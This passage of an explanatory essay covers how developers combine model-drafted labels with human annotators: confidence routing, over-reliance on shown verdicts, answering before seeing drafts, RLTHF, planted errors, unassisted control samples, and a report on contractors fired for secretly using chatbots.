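The researchers instead kept the model's verdict only where its confidence was above 62%, and used the raters' majority vote for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. This corrected about 30 more verdicts than it made wrong, and raised total accuracy to 89.3%. The raters were less accurate than the model overall, but their accuracy fell less on the hard sentences.

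This method, often called routing, does not correct the model's confident mistakes. The reported figures imply that the model got about 236 sentences wrong, about 111 of them among the 280 doubtful ones. Since nobody would check the other 125 or so, even perfect raters could have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. A higher threshold would send more sentences to people, but only thresholds below 74% clearly beat the model alone. Above that, these raters would have changed too many correct verdicts to wrong ones.

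The researchers picked the 62% threshold because it gave one of the best results on these same 1,918 sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new sentences.

### Evidence without a verdict

The researchers then tested which parts of the model's work to show raters judging the doubtful sentences. They split the raters into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different combinations of the model's search results, quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. The researchers warned the assisted groups in several places that this information could be misleading. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences for three of the groups.

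| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the model | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The last figure isn't in the paper, but it follows from the other two in its row. One chart gives 69.3% for raters without help, though 67.3% fits the other results.

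Raters who saw the model's reasoning and verdict did about 15 points better than unassisted raters on sentences the model got right and about 16 points worse on those it got wrong. The model got four in ten wrong, so the overall improvement was small and could be chance. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations gained less where the model was right but did no worse than unassisted raters where it was wrong. They still had to reach their own conclusion, and the model may have found a useful page even when its conclusion was wrong.

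Showing a verdict with the model's confidence also caused over-reliance. With a verdict alone, raters did slightly worse on the sentences the model got wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters did no better or worse with search results that lacked selected quotations, or with a "debate" that showed two complete arguments for opposite verdicts. They may have ignored the debate, since it was twice as long as the next longest display, and the researchers had not trained the model to argue both sides.

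A rough calculation, which assumes the effects in the table are the same for any set of sentences, suggests that raters who saw the verdict would do better than raters who saw only quotations if the model were right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, the model's own verdicts would be more accurate than the raters who had seen them. Showing the verdict to a person would therefore be the best option for almost no set of sentences. The effects probably do vary between sentences, so the exact limits don't mean much.

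More votes improved the result further. The researchers repeated the version with search results and quotations, collecting about six ratings per sentence. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 doubtful sentences. Combined with the model's confident verdicts, this gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the doubtful sentences went to people without help.

Every form of help made raters slower. In a further test, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. With this bonus, unassisted raters were right more often on the sentences that the model had got wrong (67.1%, compared with 61.4% without it), but their overall accuracy did not rise significantly. Raters who saw the reasoning and verdict still over-relied on them, even with the bonus.

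### What practice changed

The DeepMind researchers later ran a third round with the same pool of raters, who had by then practiced on this task and similar tasks for other teams. Without help, individual accuracy on all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing still worked, with a total accuracy of 90.3% when unassisted people judged the doubtful sentences. Showing them search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference (90.5%).

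On the doubtful sentences, the full display of reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0%, and total accuracy fell to 88.9%. These raters were good enough that the model's wrong verdicts hurt their accuracy more than its right ones helped. They may also have learned to find the right pages themselves, which would explain why the quotations stopped helping.

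Practice also casts some doubt on the 91.3%. Anyone from the earlier experiments could take part in that round, and the researchers compared its results with unassisted votes from the first round. In that later round, individual raters with quotations got 75.1% of the doubtful sentences right, almost 8 points above the unassisted raters of the second round but only 1 point above those of the third. Some of the apparent benefit of the quotations probably came from practice, as the researchers acknowledge.

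In a labeling project that runs for months, a display that helped in the pilot may be useless or harmful by the time most of the data comes in. The developer therefore has to repeat the comparison with unassisted raters, using the people who are working on the project at the time.

### Answering before seeing the draft

Some drafts come without any evidence that a developer could show separately. A pre-filled label for the tone of a message, for example, isn't based on a web page. The developer can instead ask the annotator for her own answer before showing the model's label.

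Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each photographed meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from about ten options and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavor. A simulated AI made suggestions, and the researchers had set it to miss the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

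Some participants worked alone, and others immediately saw the suggestion and an explanation. A third group had one of three designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion, which the researchers call cognitive forcing functions. In the first, participants answered before seeing the suggestion and could then change their answer. In the second, they had to click a button to see it, and in the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to replace.

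| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected and cut the share who followed the wrong suggestion from 64% to 48%. People still did much worse on meals with wrong suggestions than people who had no AI, so the designs reduced over-reliance but did not remove it. Across all meals, accuracy was about the same as when the suggestion appeared immediately. Judging from these figures, people with forcing designs were somewhat less accurate when the suggestion was right (roughly 67% compared with 72%) because the designs made them more skeptical.

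The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment supports making people pause but doesn't show that answering first is better than a button or a delay. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex to use, at an average of 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64. When the AI was wrong, participants who enjoy mental effort, according to a short questionnaire, became significantly better at the full task. The improvement among the others was too small to distinguish from chance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), too much disruption can also increase mental load, lower performance and reduce trust.

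Answering before seeing the model's label also removes the time saving. An annotator who needs 20 seconds to label an item and 5 to compare her label with the model's spends 25 seconds, compared with 20 if she worked alone. In return for the extra time, the developer gets two independent answers.

*WhoSaidIt* had Duolingo's annotators label items without first seeing the model's labels, to reduce anchoring. A senior expert then reviewed some of the items on which the annotators and the model disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it. The study had no comparison group that saw the model's labels first, so it can't show how much anchoring this order prevented.

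The model may still have influenced the labels indirectly. Experts wrote the annotation guidelines from patterns that GPT-4o helped summarize, and disagreement with a model's predictions determined which texts annotators were most likely to see. The paper acknowledges that using a language model could pull the dataset toward that model's decisions.

Checking the items where an annotator and a model disagree works better when their mistakes are independent. Suppose they are, and each gets 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no items wrong. The two then disagree on 180 items and are both wrong on 10. If a senior reviewer settles the disagreements and is right 90% of the time, 18 of those remain wrong, for a total of 28 errors. If the annotator and the model were both wrong on 50 items, they would disagree on only 100, and about 60 errors would remain. Having the annotator answer before she sees the model's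 draft helps keep her mistakes independent.

### Finding the hard items without a confidence score

Routing needs a signal that tells the developer which drafts are doubtful, and not every model gives reliable confidence scores. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, get the signal from a reward model instead. GPT-4o first picks the better response in each of many preference pairs. The researchers train a reward model on these choices and then score the same pairs with it. For each pair, they compute

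Δ = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

where r is the reward model's score. A large positive Δ means that GPT-4o's choice fits the general pattern of its other choices. If Δ is near zero or negative, the choice doesn't fit the pattern and is more likely to be wrong.

People label pairs from the low end of this ranking. The researchers then train a new reward model on the human-labeled pairs and the machine-labeled pairs with a high Δ, leaving out the doubtful pairs in the middle. They repeat the human labels several times in the data so that the many machine labels don't outweigh them. The new reward model ranks the pairs again, and people label another batch.

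On HH-RLHF, a public set of preferences about helpful and harmless answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference 74.7% of the time. After several rounds in which people labeled targeted pairs, 6% of the data in total, the reward model agreed 89.6% of the time on separate test pairs. On TL;DR, a set of summaries, agreement rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7% of the data. The gain per human label was 15.9 times as large for targeted pairs as for the same number of randomly chosen pairs on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as large on TL;DR. Repeating the rounds without human labels brought almost no improvement.

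Xu and colleagues also trained models with DPO on the resulting labels. On HH-RLHF, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as judge, preferred the answers of the model trained on targeted labels to those of an SFT baseline in 58.1% of comparisons. The model trained on human labels for every pair won 55.7% of its comparisons with the baseline, and the model trained on GPT-4o's labels alone won 49.2%. The researchers think their method beat full human labeling because it leaves out noisy labels. Since the judge is also a language model, it might favor habits that the trained models learned from GPT-4o's labels.

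The human labels seem to come from the original datasets, so those annotators never saw GPT-4o's choice. A developer who uses the method with live annotators would have to hide that choice from them. Annotators would get the pairs that GPT-4o is most likely to get wrong, so showing its choice would give them a bad suggestion more often than in a random sample.

The method also reverses GPT-4o's choice without asking anyone when Δ is strongly negative. This saves labels, but Δ can also be strongly negative because the case is unusual and the usual preference doesn't apply. Even if most reversals fix mistakes, a few will overwrite correct choices. To catch larger misunderstandings, users check a sample of less than 0.1% of the pairs, taken from those where the reward model agrees most strongly with GPT-4o. If users often disagree with these choices, the developer has to rewrite the instructions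 before going on.

### Planting known errors

None of these measures shows a developer how many errors her own reviewers miss. She can find out by mixing drafts she knows are wrong in with the ordinary ones and counting how many the reviewers correct. Buçinca and colleagues did this by making their simulated AI fail on chosen meals, and the 8% and 27% in the table above are the resulting catch rates. They also had people do the task without AI, so they could tell that the suggestions had caused most of the misses.

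The catch rate makes it possible to estimate how many real errors remain. If reviewers correct n real errors and their catch rate is c, there were about n/c errors to begin with, and about

n(1 − c)/c

are left. Suppose reviewers correct 90 errors in 5,000 drafts and catch 60% of the planted ones. The drafts then contained about 150 errors, and 60 are still there.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how realistic the planted errors are. If reviewers in this example catch 60% of the planted errors but only 30% of the real ones, the drafts contained 300 real errors, and 210 remain. Real model errors that experts have already corrected are better to plant than invented ones, because they are the kind of mistake reviewers have to find.

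The test is also less precise with few planted errors. If reviewers catch 30 of 50, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. With 200 planted errors, the margin is about 7 points. But 20 are enough to identify a reviewer who approves almost everything, such as the translator in Riley and colleagues' study who kept 79% of the planted false marks. A reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% would catch four or fewer of 20 only about three times in 10,000.

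Each planted error takes as long to check as a real draft and adds nothing to the dataset. Planted errors also make errors more common, which probably inflates the measured catch rate. The developer must record them and remove them before training. She should also include some difficult drafts that she knows are right, because a reviewer who changes everything would have a perfect catch rate, and only the reviewer's spoil rate would show the problem.

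### An unassisted control sample

Planted errors can measure anchoring only when items have a right answer. For matters of judgement, a developer can have other people label a random sample of items without drafts and compare their labels with those made from drafts, much as Schroeder and colleagues did for suggested themes.

The sample can also correct statistics computed from the assisted labels. Suppose annotators have labeled 10,000 posts with a model's suggestions on screen and marked 30% as offensive. For a random 500 of these posts, other people also worked without suggestions. In those 500, 31% of the assisted labels and 25% of the unassisted ones say "offensive", so the suggestions raised the figure by 6 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 posts is 30 − 6 = 24%. Written as a formula, it is

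estimate = mean of assisted labels over all items + mean of (unassisted label − assisted label) over the sample

Statisticians call this approach prediction-powered inference. In its usual form, a model's predictions take the place of the assisted labels.

The developer could also ignore the 10,000 assisted labels and report the 25% from the sample, but the corrected estimate is more precise if the two kinds of label mostly agree. If they differ on 10% of the sampled posts, its standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the sample alone. She would need almost 900 unassisted labels to get the same precision without the assisted ones. If the two kinds of label were nearly unrelated, using the assisted labels would make the estimate less precise.

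The correction applies to overall estimates, such as how common a theme is or how often a model is right. It doesn't identify which of the 10,000 labels are wrong, so a classifier trained on them still learns from the anchored ones. It also treats the unassisted labels as the standard. Where the model's labels are more accurate, as they may have been in Thakur and colleagues' test of citation support, the correction would move the estimate away from the truth.

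The sample has to be random. The texts that Duolingo's annotators relabeled would not be suitable, because they overrepresent cases where a model and an earlier annotator disagreed. The sample also has to be recent, because people improve with practice, as DeepMind's raters did.

### Drafts that the developer cannot see

An unassisted sample is only useful if the annotators work without help, and some use a chatbot on their own initiative. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, drew on internal documents and conversations with three contractors to report for the news site 404 Media that contractors working on OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One document bans contractors who review other contractors' work from using AI, including Grammarly and automatic translation, to review or to write feedback or comments.

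All three contractors told Cox that reviewers may not use AI, and two said that people had been removed for it. One of the two called using it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". One contractor admitted using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which had employed two of the contractors, told Cox that its contracts prohibit language models and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, the 404 Media report contained no detailed public reply from OpenAI.

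The article relies on anonymous contractors and a few documents. It gives no count of the people removed, though one document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, and it gives no evidence of how much of the data came from a chatbot.

OpenAI has given contractors model-written drafts, such as CriticGPT's critiques. This is compatible with the ban because a developer that supplies the drafts knows which model wrote them and which items came with one, and it has both the draft and the final version. It can count the changes, use the two versions as a preference pair, plant errors, hide the verdict, and withhold drafts from a random group of annotators. If the model turns out to have a recurring flaw, the developer can find every item it may have affected.

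When a contractor pastes an item into a chatbot and submits the answer, it enters the dataset as the contractor's independent judgement. The developer can't tell which model wrote it or whether the contractor read it, so it can't estimate a catch rate or remove the affected items later. If the chatbot is ChatGPT and the task is to rate ChatGPT's answers, the developer may be paying for ChatGPT's ratings of its own answers. Contractors who use the same chatbot will also agree with one another, which looks like good quality in the usual checks.

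Secret use of model drafts also distorts the control sample. Suppose people choose the same label as the model 40% of the time when they work without help and 84% of the time when they see its label, so the true effect of showing the label is 44 percentage points. If a fifth of the supposedly unassisted annotators copy the model, the control group's agreement with it rises to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 100 = 52%, and the measured effect shrinks to 32 points. The developer would then underestimate how much its drafts influence people.

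Enforcing the ban is hard. The document Cox saw tells reviewers not to use AI detection tools, because they are unreliable, and to "judge the overall pattern, not one clue". Reviewers look for repetitive words, heavy use of em dashes and very fast work. These signs can implicate innocent contractors, since some write that way or work fast. They are also of little use for ratings and labels, where the contractor may submit only a click, with no writing style to examine.

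Developers could learn more from items whose answers they already know. A chatbot will get many of these right, so the check works best if it includes items that common chatbots are known to get wrong in the same way. Known-answer items would also expose contractors who choose responses at random or deliberately pick the worst one, which a ban on AI doesn't address. A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes did this.
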